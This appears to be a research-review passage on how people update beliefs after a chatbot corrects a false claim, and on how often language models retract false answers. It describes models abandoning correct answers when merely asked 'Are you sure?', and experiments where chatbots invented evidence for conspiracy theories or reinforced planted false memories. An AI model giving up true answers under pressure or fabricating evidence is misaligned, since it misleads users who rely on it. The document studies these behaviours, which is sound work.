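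### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. In their model, a person holds a current belief and adjusts it as new information arrives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the rule in this form:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the new statement − reference point)

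When people judge whether a claim is true, the strength of each new statement is measured from a reference point of zero and ranges from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favor). The statement's weight is the person's sensitivity to such evidence multiplied by the old belief if the statement opposes the claim, or by 1 minus the old belief if it supports the claim. The stronger the current belief, the more an opposing statement lowers it and the less a supporting one raises it, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call a contrast effect in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*.

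When people estimate an amount, such as how likable someone is, they compare each new item with their current estimate and move the estimate toward the item's value, as in a running average.

Suppose the chatbot gives the homeowner two reasons to think her policy covers floods and two reasons to think it doesn't. Each reason has a strength of 0.5, her sensitivity is 1, and her initial belief that she is covered is 0.5. The first supporting reason raises her belief to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

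| Order of statements | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, for, against, against | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Against, against, for, for | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The four statements balance, so someone who weighed them equally would end at 0.5 in either order. The homeowner instead ends up favoring the side she heard last. Her belief is already high when the first opposing statement arrives, so that statement can lower it a lot.

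This calculation assumes that she updates after each statement. If nobody asks for her opinion until the end, she may instead start from the first statement and adjust once for her overall impression of the rest, which we can represent simply as the average of the other three statements. When the supporting statements come first, that average is about −0.17, and she ends at 0.75 − (0.75 × 0.17), or about 0.63. In the reverse order she ends at about 0.38, so she now favors whichever side she heard first.

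Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for a mixture of supporting and opposing statements also depend on how long and how complicated the sequence is.

| Sequence | Asked after every statement | Asked once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |

A short sequence has up to about a dozen items, and a long one has 17 or more. Complex items are hard to hold in mind together, so people process them one at a time even if they have to answer only once. In long sequences, people grow tired and respond less to each new item, which favors the early ones. The flood conversation is short and its replies are simple. Real chatbot replies often run to several paragraphs, which would make recency more likely.

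When all the evidence points the same way, the model predicts no order effect for people who update step by step. For example, supporting statements with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 raise the homeowner's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 in either order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and, as predicted, found a recency effect when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the items conflicted more sharply, and it persisted after training in the task.

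A false claim can leave some residual belief even when the later statement weighs more. Suppose the homeowner hears a false claim of strength 0.8, which raises her belief in it from 0.5 to 0.9, and then an equally strong true one, which lowers that belief to 0.18. The true statement outweighed the false one, since the reverse order would have left her at 0.82. But if she had heard only the true statement, she would have ended at 0.1, so the false claim left a residual belief of 0.08. The case for measuring impressions therefore doesn't depend on early claims outweighing later ones.

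### When the scorer asks

The most important result for scoring is that readers' answers can depend on when they are asked what they believe. A scorer who asks after every reply will tend to find that the correction worked well, while one who asks only at the end may find that the early claim had more influence than the correction.

Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, compared step-by-step ratings with end-of-series ratings in 80 children, aged about six and nine. In one task, the children judged how good a story child had been all year by looking at four of Santa's file cards, each marked "nice" or "naughty". They gave a rating after every card, and later saw the same sequences again and rated each one only at the end. The step-by-step ratings showed strong recency, while the end-of-series ratings showed neither recency nor primacy. Most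 of the children gave the end-of-series ratings after practising with the other method, which could have affected the comparison.

In an earlier study of impressions, Stewart found that the first items weighed more when people gave one rating at the end (primacy), while the last items weighed more when they rated after every item (recency). *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as a reason to suspect that repeated ratings can hide the influence of an early false claim.

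The delay before the last rating matters too. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* summarizes experiments in which recency appeared when people answered soon after the last item, and primacy appeared when the interval was long enough. A scorer who rates after every reply and stops right after reply 5 has therefore made two choices that favor the correction.

Asking people for a judgment can also change what they later believe. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through, which affected their final one. Asking the homeowner for a probability after reply 3 might commit her to the false claim or make her think harder about it.

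A scorer can avoid much of this by asking each reader only once, with different groups asked at different points. One randomly chosen group reports its beliefs after reply 3, and another does so after all five replies. This shows what people believe when they might cancel a policy, without an earlier question influencing the final answers. The method needs more readers, and it can't stop people from updating as they read, which Schlottmann notes they often do even when they expect no question until the end.

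One advantage of repeated ratings is that they show who changed their mind. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) studies people's repeated reports of how likely an AI system is to be correct, and separates whether a report changes at all from how much it changes. An average can hide this difference. If three of ten homeowners ignore the correction and stay at 0.95 while the other seven drop to 0.02, the average is about 0.3, though no one's rating is close to that.

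### John and the retracted accusations

In a 2024 study, Mickelberg, Walker, Ecker and others had participants read statements about a man named John and repeatedly rate their impression of him. One statement accused him of something immoral and was later retracted. They found no continued influence of the accusation in any of the four experiments.

The 2025 follow-up tested whether the repeated ratings were the reason. In each of three new experiments, about 300 people read 27 statements about John and rated him only afterwards. The 13th statement was an accusation, and the 15th was consistent with it, for example by saying that John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist. For some participants, the 19th statement retracted the accusation. A control group read a harmless statement in place of the accusation. The table compares John's likability, on a seven-point scale, with his rating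 in the control group.

| Accusation | Never retracted | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbors' chestnut tree | −0.69 | +0.08 |

Of the retracted accusations, only the one about the dog had a statistically significant effect. Mickelberg and colleagues conclude that the rating method can't satisfactorily explain the earlier results. If it did, a single rating at the end should have shown continued influence in all three experiments.

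The results are less contradictory than one success and two failures suggest. About a fifth of the original effect remained for both the affair and the dog, but the accusation about the dog did twice as much damage to begin with, so its remaining effect was easier to detect. Further tests couldn't establish that the remaining effects of the affair and the tree were negligible, and the average across the three experiments was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.09), so a small continued influence is still possible. No experiment in either study randomly assigned people to rate John once or repeatedly, so the rating method may also matter somewhat.

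Even the largest remaining share is far smaller than in the warehouse experiments. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest this is because a fire needs a cause, while John's behavior has many possible explanations. False claims may also last longer when they fit what people already believe. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (2024), fictional candidates got lower ratings after a corrected accusation than candidates who had never been accused, both immediately and up to two days later. The claim about flood cover should be easier to give up because it doesn't explain an event, but harder because it matches a common misconception about home insurance.

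### Before, during or after

A speaker can also attach a warning to a false claim instead of correcting it later. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in experiments with 2,683 people. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and others just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

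| When the tag appeared | Change in misclassified headlines after a week | Change in rated accuracy of false headlines (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other | +0.042 (not significant) |
| During | 8.6% fewer | −0.081 |
| After | 25.3% fewer | −0.123 |

All changes are relative to the control group. Brashier and colleagues think the late tag worked best because it gave people feedback on a judgment they had just made, which helped them remember the tag. If the main problem were that people refuse to revise their beliefs, the early tag should have worked best.

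The advantage of waiting is less certain for an AI system's false claims, because the 25.3% figure also covers true headlines, for which tags shown after reading clearly did better. For false headlines alone, the difference between tags shown during and after reading was not statistically significant. Both did better than tags shown before reading, which is a reason not to rely on an opening warning in place of a correction.

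In this experiment, "after" meant moments later. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might help more, since students sometimes learn better from delayed feedback, but they didn't test this. Delaying a retraction weakened it in Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis but not in Johnson and Seifert's experiment. Even if people remembered delayed corrections better, a chatbot that notices its mistake should not wait to correct it, because the homeowner could cancel her flood policy in the meantime.

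### A reader who asks questions

In all of these experiments, the experimenter chose what people read next. The homeowner partly chooses this through her questions, and asking them may change how she updates. To ask whether she can now cancel her other policy, she has to form a view at that point, much as she would if asked for a rating. If so, conversation should encourage step-by-step updating and therefore recency, which would help a late correction. But she may ask only about the consequences of the false claim, and so build on it before the correction arrives.

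The belief-adjustment model also treats each statement as separate evidence, but reply 4 retracts reply 1 rather than adding evidence against it. The ball-drawing experiment suggests that treating reply 4 as an ordinary opposing statement would overstate its effect.

Readers also consider why a speaker is telling them something. Barnett and colleagues asked 723 people to judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant showed them one stick, and everyone knew the contestant would be rewarded for a verdict of "longer". A six-inch stick slightly supports that verdict, but the two-thirds of participants who expected the contestant to show the longest stick took it as evidence against it. Their average belief was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the other participants averaged 50.1. A basic version of Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which doesn't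 account for the speaker's motives, fitted the answers worst of all the models tested.

By the same reasoning, a homeowner who thinks the chatbot is trying to sell her a policy might discount reply 1 and find reply 5 unusually convincing, because it goes against the seller's interest. The stick experiment didn't test this, since the contestants could choose which stick to show but couldn't lie or take anything back.

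In a direct test, people would question a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy, and researchers would randomly vary whether it made a false claim before giving the true answer. Some participants would report their beliefs after every reply, others only at the end, and others only a week later. The participants would need to be people, because a language model used in their place may have order effects of its own.

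## What happens when a chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee's experiment with Drew, the friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, is the closest to that test so far. Each participant chatted with Drew for about 15 minutes. After some small talk, Drew made its claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and the participant rated how much they believed it. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew itself, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page, depending on which of three groups they were in.

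Experiments like this are rare. Sen and Lee list eight earlier studies of correction or trust repair. In six, an outside source made the correction, and the two that looked at self-correction measured trust but not belief. Drew pointed out its own mistake without the participant objecting first, just as the flood chatbot does in reply 4.

| Who corrected Drew | Fall in belief in the false claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
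|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All ratings are on seven-point scales, so belief could fall by six points at most. Belief fell by similar amounts in all three groups, and Sen and Lee conclude that the corrections worked equally well, but the experiment was too small to establish that. They recruited 120 people, but their statistical tests imply that they analysed only 102, or about 34 per group. With groups of that size, they could easily have missed a difference of half a point, so their failure to find the advantage that meta-analysis has found for corrections from the original source is unsurprising. Since everyone heard the false claim, we also can't tell from these falls how much of its effect remained.

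Drew's correction was also more thorough than most. Drew asked participants why they believed the claim, challenged their reasons with evidence and invited them to reflect. The flood chatbot only withdraws its claim and states the right answer, so the homeowner's belief might weaken less.

People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew made the correction (a correlation of 0.38). There was no such link in the other two groups. Sen and Lee take this as evidence that a bond with the chatbot makes its corrections more effective. But being convinced could also have led participants to look back on the whole chat more warmly, if they rated the relationship after the correction, as the procedure suggests.

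### What the trust ratings compare

The difference in trust is clearer. Participants rated Drew about 0.8 points more trustworthy when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it, and they rated its expertise higher by a similar amount. In the other two groups, some people reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness as a trick. One thought the chatbot had been so pleasant because it was covering up a lie.

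Sen and Lee describe self-correction as the only method that didn't damage Drew's credibility. But they measured trust only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether trust in Drew rose, held steady, or fell less than in the other groups. Some participants in the self-correction group said they trusted Drew less than before the mistake.

Everyone in the experiment also learned that Drew had been wrong, so it can't show how self-correction compares with silence about an error nobody has noticed. A company deciding whether its chatbot should admit mistakes will want that comparison. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people flawed chains of reasoning from a language model. Those who spotted the error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who had read a sound chain. A chatbot that admits a mistake nobody had noticed may therefore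 lose some trust, though less than if somebody else exposes it later.

However, Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people judged agents that corrected their own errors to be more capable than agents that made none. The encounters were brief and practical, with no friendly conversation beforehand. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, some people who were asked to think aloud while using ChatGPT gave its inconsistent answers as a reason to trust it less.

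These findings may be compatible. Without reply 4, the flood chatbot's replies 3 and 5 would look inconsistent, but reply 4 lets the homeowner see that the chatbot changed its answer on purpose. No experiment seems to have compared the two versions directly.

Many users say that errors hardly affect their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants reported no change in their trust in language models after encountering made-up answers, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. These figures are self-reported, and one participant who had grown suspicious of ChatGPT still used it as much as before.

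### Correction by a second chatbot

The experiments by Costello and colleagues are much larger, with 3,996 participants across four studies, but the chatbot that misled people didn't correct itself. The experimenters told participants that it had misled them, and then a second copy of the model took over. The second copy was given the whole first conversation, including the instructions the participant had never seen, and was told to use its first message to rebut every incorrect point. It introduced itself as a new speaker, which makes it more like Dr. Kerry than Drew.

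One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. Their confidence rose to 99% after a conversation in which GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction.

The average changes were far smaller. In the first two studies, people whom the chatbot had misled ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, but their belief was still about 6 points higher in the first study and 10 points higher in the second than that of people who heard only the case against it. Just before the correction, the gap had been about 25 points in both studies, so the correction closed roughly three quarters of it in the first and three fifths in the second. In the fourth study, which used newer models, corrections again reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

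Participants were randomly assigned a case to hear, so the groups should have been alike at the start. But their experiences then differed in ways that could make the 6 and 10 points too low or too high as estimates of residual belief. They could be too low because being told outright that a chatbot has deceived you is a stronger reason for doubt than anything in reply 4, so an ordinary correction might have closed less of the gap. They could be too high because the correction covered less ground than the comparison group's conversation, as the opening section noted, and participants could end it after sending a single message.

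Corrections look more effective when the comparison group is told nothing. In a survey experiment with 1,576 parents, Burston, Sun and colleagues showed some of them a false claim about the HPV vaccine followed by a bot's correction. These parents ended up with more accurate beliefs than a control group that saw neither. But the bot was correcting somebody else's claim, not its own. And because the control group didn't see the correct information, the experiment doesn't show whether the false claim still affected parents' beliefs after the correction.

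A correction that deals only with false statements can also miss much of what misled people. In Costello and colleagues' third study, the experimenters told GPT-4o to argue for the conspiracy theory using only accurate claims. An automated fact-checker rated about 6% of its claims as false, compared with 23% in the second study, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. In the first two studies, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average conversation. The models had selected suggestive facts and left out the context.

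In the flood conversation, a careful correction would therefore also address the true but misleading remark about the deductible, by explaining that the deductible doesn't matter here because the insurer won't pay for flood damage.

### What the correction should contain

The content of a correction may matter more for belief than who makes it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect persisted when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, framed the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the whole dialogue with one tailored message. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially.

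This is consistent with Sen and Lee's results, where belief in the claim fell by similar amounts in three groups that all received evidence against it. It also suggests that replies 4 and 5 could be stronger. In both, the chatbot admits its error and gives the right answer, but gives the homeowner no reason to believe this answer over the earlier one. One message quoting the flood exclusion from her policy might persuade her more than a long apology.

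Tone also matters. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025), 304 people rated a set of statements before and after reading an AI response to each. The responses varied in how much detail they gave and how confident they sounded. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also moved people's ratings toward the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides, which is what the homeowner has to do.

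A surprising number of participants moved away from the AI's position. Wu and colleagues found that these people had often misread which side the AI was on, and that these shifts were more common when the AI sounded unsure. A chatbot that surrounds its correction with apologies and qualifications may be misread too. The homeowner could take "I may not have been fully accurate about your flood coverage" only as a warning about the details of her cover.

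Research on apologies mostly concerns trust. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), users broadly preferred a chatbot apology that explained the error to a rote or an empathic one, though some found the responses too long. The user had already pointed out the mistake before the chatbot apologised. Because every version included an apology, the study can't show whether apologising helps at all. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, reports conflicting results on explanations. In one study, an apology with an explanation reduced distrust more than one without. In another, an explanation restored less trust than a commitment to do better.

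*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robots that work alongside people, notes that such promises can backfire when the failures continue. Sen and Lee tested only one mistake and one correction, so they leave open whether self-correction stops protecting a chatbot's credibility after a certain number of mistakes.

### False memories after a week

Sen and Lee's participants met Drew only once, and Costello and colleagues asked for the last rating right after the correction, so neither experiment shows whether a chatbot's correction lasts. Two experiments on false memories show how well a chatbot can plant an error. One of them tested people again a week later, but nobody corrected the errors in the meantime.

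Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. Some then answered 25 questions from a "police chatbot", five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. When a participant accepted the false detail, the chatbot praised the answer and elaborated on it. Other participants answered the same questions in a survey or from a chatbot that gave no feedback, and a control group skipped these questions. Everyone then answered questions about what they had seen.

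| Group | False memories at once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that praised and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Chatbot without feedback | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |

Each figure is the share of the five misleading details that participants remembered as real. The first row hardly changes over the week, so the false memories persisted, as the paper reports. But the control group's errors nearly doubled in that time, so the difference between the two groups, which is the equivalent of residual belief, shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 points.

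Both chatbots asked the same misleading questions, but the one that confirmed people's answers produced about ten points more false memories. Reply 3 in the flood conversation confirms an error in a similar way, with the phrase "as mentioned".

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 participants read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary, others discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot caused more false recollections than the misleading summary. Most of the psychology experiments on corrected claims used written text, so their results may underestimate how persistent an error from a conversation can be.

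### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that whether a reader stops believing a chatbot after catching it in several mistakes depends on whether anyone shows the reader the right answers.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. After each conversation, the screen showed the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. The second experiment was the same, except that the screen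 never showed the correct answers.

The third experiment made the last test harder. The fifth question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
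| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never saw the correct answers trusted a consistently wrong assistant as readily as a consistently right one. (The wrong assistant's apparent advantage in the last row was not statistically significant.) In the first experiment, even students who saw the correct answers were slow to stop trusting the wrong assistant. It persuaded 61% of them, though they then rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. About 40% would have been expected to switch by chance, because they were so unsure of their answers. In the third experiment, where students were confident and had seen the correct answers, the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 21%. This was still well above the roughly 3% expected by chance, though the difference was not statistically significant.

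The students also struggled to tell why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose assistant was always wrong rated "it made errors" and "it was told to mislead me" as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

Students in the second experiment who didn't have the correct answers still noticed some errors. In the first four conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of, the wrong assistant persuaded 53% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the right assistant. But resisting the wrong assistant didn't make them more suspicious of it by the fifth conversation. The homeowner is in a worse position because she is asking about something she doesn't know.

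Most chatbot users aren't shown the correct answer after each conversation, so the chatbot's own corrections may be the only sign they get that it makes mistakes. Jones and colleagues didn't test the effect of such corrections, because they told their assistants to defend an assigned answer, not to correct earlier ones. But their results suggest that correcting a false claim also gives the reader useful evidence about how far to trust the next answer. Sen and Lee's results suggest that readers may draw the wrong conclusion from a correction.

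The third experiment also tested a hint, a single message that gave an answer with no reasons. The hint persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%. *Just the Facts* found that one tailored message can work as well as a dialogue. Together, these results suggest that the reasons matter more for persuasion than the back-and-forth, which is another argument for quoting the policy in reply 5.

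### When more trust helps the reader

Some of Sen and Lee's participants trusted Drew after its correction because they thought it had learned from the mistake. One said the correction showed that Drew updates its sources when it is wrong. But Drew was following the experimenters' plan and had learned nothing. Ordinary chatbots don't usually change their underlying model after a single conversation either, so another homeowner who asks the flood chatbot the same question tomorrow may well get reply 1.

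Extra trust matters because it affects what people believe next. Across Costello and colleagues' four studies, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. In the first study, even people who had been misled came to trust AI more. Their trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after they heard the false case for a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 points among people who heard the case against it. The experimenters took these ratings before revealing the deception.

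Relying on a chatbot does little harm while it is right, but people who lose the habit of checking will be more exposed when it is wrong. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Discussing the items with a chatbot improved their accuracy by 21%. The advice was unusually dependable because the researchers had tested the system beforehand and removed the items it got wrong. But by the fourth week, participants' accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. Fatigue or harder items could explain some of that drop.

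Whether the homeowner gains from trusting the chatbot more depends on how often it is right and how much she would lose from a mistake. Suppose she gains *g* by acting on a right answer and loses *c* by acting on a wrong one. Relying on the chatbot is worthwhile if its accuracy is above *c* / (*g* + *c*). If she loses four times as much from a mistake as she gains from a right answer, the chatbot has to be right more than 80% of the time. The threshold is much higher for a decision such as cancelling flood cover, where a mistake could mean she loses her house. A correction that raises her trust helps her if the chatbot's accuracy was already well above the threshold, even though the chatbot hasn't improved, and harms her if its accuracy is below it.

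A correction justifies some extra trust in a chatbot's final answers, but not in its first ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its first answers wrong and later corrects half of those mistakes without withdrawing anything true. Then 5% of its final answers are wrong, but its first answer to a new question still has a 10% chance of being wrong. It would be sensible for the homeowner to ask the chatbot to check its answer against her policy before she cancels anything, because its candor about an earlier mistake doesn't make its next reply safe to act on.

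A scorer who asks the user only about floods won't learn whether she trusts the chatbot too much. It would help to also ask how likely she thinks its next answer is to be right. If she says 98% and the chatbot's first answers are right 90% of the time, the conversation has left her overconfident by eight percentage points, even if she is now certain that her policy excludes floods.

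## How often models take back false answers, and true ones

Few tested models correct half of their mistakes without ever withdrawing a true claim, a record that would justify some extra trust in their final answers. Many leave most of their mistakes uncorrected, and many also withdraw true answers when someone objects, so a scorer who gives credit for retractions has to count both failures.

### Recall and precision

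Yang and Jia measure retraction with two ratios:

retraction recall = false answers retracted / all false answers

retraction precision = false answers retracted / all answers retracted

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 insurance questions and gets 20 wrong. If it retracts five answers, four of them false, its recall is 4/20, or 20%, and its precision is 4/5, or 80%. If it retracts all 100, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. A scorer who rewarded recall alone would rate the second policy higher, even though its retractions don't help the reader tell false answers from true ones.

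### Mistakes a model can recognise

Yang and Jia wanted to know whether models retract mistakes they can recognise, so they built their tests from each model's own answers. They might ask a model to name a politician born in New York City. If it answered Hillary Clinton, they asked separately where Clinton was born, and kept the example only if the model's reply contradicted its first answer. They then gave the model the original question and answer and let it continue writing, without asking it to check anything. In a second set of questions, they named a celebrity's parent and asked for the child.

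| Model | Birthplace questions: recall | Precision | Parent questions: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

These models rarely retracted answers, but they were usually right when they did. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did better on the birthplace questions. It retracted 53% of its false answers (recall), and 91% of the answers it retracted were false (precision).

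Precision is high partly because about half of the birthplace answers in the test are false. Llama 8B's figures imply that it withdrew about 2.8% of its true answers. If it withdrew true and false answers at the same rates in a set of 1,000 answers of which only 100 were false, it would make about 26 justified retractions and 25 unjustified ones, and its precision would fall to about 50%. The share of true answers withdrawn doesn't depend on the mix in this way, so it is a better figure to publish alongside recall.

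Recall also depended on wording. It rose from 26% to 46% when the question began "Can you name", and fell to 6% when it ended "Just name one". Llama often stopped writing right after giving a name, so it didn't go on to retract it. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to make the model continue, recall rose to 57% on the birthplace questions but didn't improve on the parent questions.

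### Belief at the moment of answering

To see why models did not retract such mistakes, Yang and Jia trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to separate true from false answers to unrelated quiz questions. On the test answers, the probes were much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. This suggests that a model often treats its false answer as true while giving it, even if it can identify the answer as false when asked separately.

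Yang and Jia then altered this state. Pushing it toward "this answer is false" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including true ones, while pushing it the other way nearly eliminated retractions. This is good evidence that the model's momentary belief drives retraction. But changing the belief this way didn't make it more accurate. Llama's recall on the birthplace questions rose to 93%, while its precision fell to 52%, about what it would get by retracting answers at random. Fine-tuning worked better because it brought the belief closer to the facts.

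Signal-detection theory offers a way to separate a model's readiness to retract from its ability to choose the right claims. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses it to study when models act, and the same formula fits retraction:

d′ = z(share of false answers retracted) − z(share of true answers retracted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that retracts true and false answers equally often scores zero, however often it retracts. Steering made Llama much more likely to retract answers but much worse at choosing which ones to retract. Without steering, it retracted 25.8% of its false answers and 2.8% of its true ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3. With steering, those shares rose to roughly 93% and 87%, and d′ fell to about 0.3.

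The probes also complicate the use of neutral questions to detect lies. If the flood chatbot said outside a sales conversation that the policy excludes floods, that would show it knew enough to get reply 1 right, but not whether it was treating reply 1 as false while writing it.

### Newer models

Yang and Jia mainly tested small models from 2024 that don't reason at length before answering. They left out reasoning models because these often revise their answers while thinking. Such revisions can improve the final answer, but they don't show whether the model would correct a reply it has already given.

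No published study seems to have repeated this exact test on current models, but related studies cover more recent systems. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models overlook errors in their own output that they would fix in someone else's text. It measured this blind spot at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. As with the added "is", the models seem able to check themselves but often don't do so unprompted.

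Newer models differ widely in how well they revise their answers on a second pass. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which tests the classification of astronomical images and data, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many of its mistakes and changed no right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 corrected some mistakes but also changed some right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept all 6 of its right answers and all 29 of its wrong ones, so it would have received a perfect score if only lost right answers were penalized.

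*Certainty robustness* (2026) asked models "Are you sure?" after each of 200 questions. The percentages below follow from its counts.

| Model | Right at first | False answers corrected | True answers abandoned | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 of 31 (23%) | 2 of 169 (1%) | 174 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 of 67 (9%) | 72 of 133 (54%) | 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 of 127 (9%) | 6 of 73 (8%) | 79 |

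Llama 4 Scout gained more right answers than Gemini 3 Pro because it had more false answers to begin with. It corrected false answers at a barely higher rate than it abandoned true ones. Newer models have since replaced these models, but their gains will also depend on how many of their initial answers are false.

### When doubt helps

"Are you sure?" contains no evidence, so a model that gives up a true answer in response has given in to pressure. But the question can also prompt a useful check. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects in four small open models, using multiple-choice questions and the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

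Qwen3-4B at first corrected few of its false answers mostly because Lee limited it to short replies. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments) to respond to the challenge, it corrected 12.3% of its false answers and abandoned 8.4% of its true ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right beforehand. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of false answers it corrects and *k* the share of true answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

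(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is positive only when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). With Qwen3-4B's rates for long replies, the threshold is 76%. If a flood chatbot had the same rates but was right 90% of the time, asking "Are you sure?" after every answer would lower its accuracy by about 8 points.

Smaller models do worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged the answers of two models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 42% of cases, but corrected only about 13% of wrong answers. Reasoning can help. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that it reduces switching away from right answers more than switching away from wrong ones.

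### Suggestions and majorities

Users often propose another answer when they express doubt. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* tested this on 17 models with three sets of clinical questions. A model first chose between a wrong answer, such as an incorrect diagnosis, and "none of the above". If it correctly chose "none of the above", the researchers offered either the right answer or another wrong one and asked whether it would switch.

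On questions based on the US medical licensing exam, the models accepted 66% of right suggestions and 36% of wrong ones on average. Three Qwen 3 models accepted both kinds 47 to 49% of the time, so their agreement did not indicate whether a suggestion was right. GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of right suggestions and only 4% of wrong ones, though it accepted 20% of wrong ones on a set of complex real cases. In another test, the same model abandoned over half of its true answers when asked "Are you sure?" The two tests used different questions and challenges, and perhaps different settings, so a model's result on one test of capitulation is a poor predictor of its result on another.

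These models were giving up "none of the above" rather than a positive claim. The same study also showed models the right answer first, then the wrong ones one at a time. On the licensing questions, they chose the right answer and kept it to the end 41% of the time, compared with 57% accuracy when they saw all the options at once.

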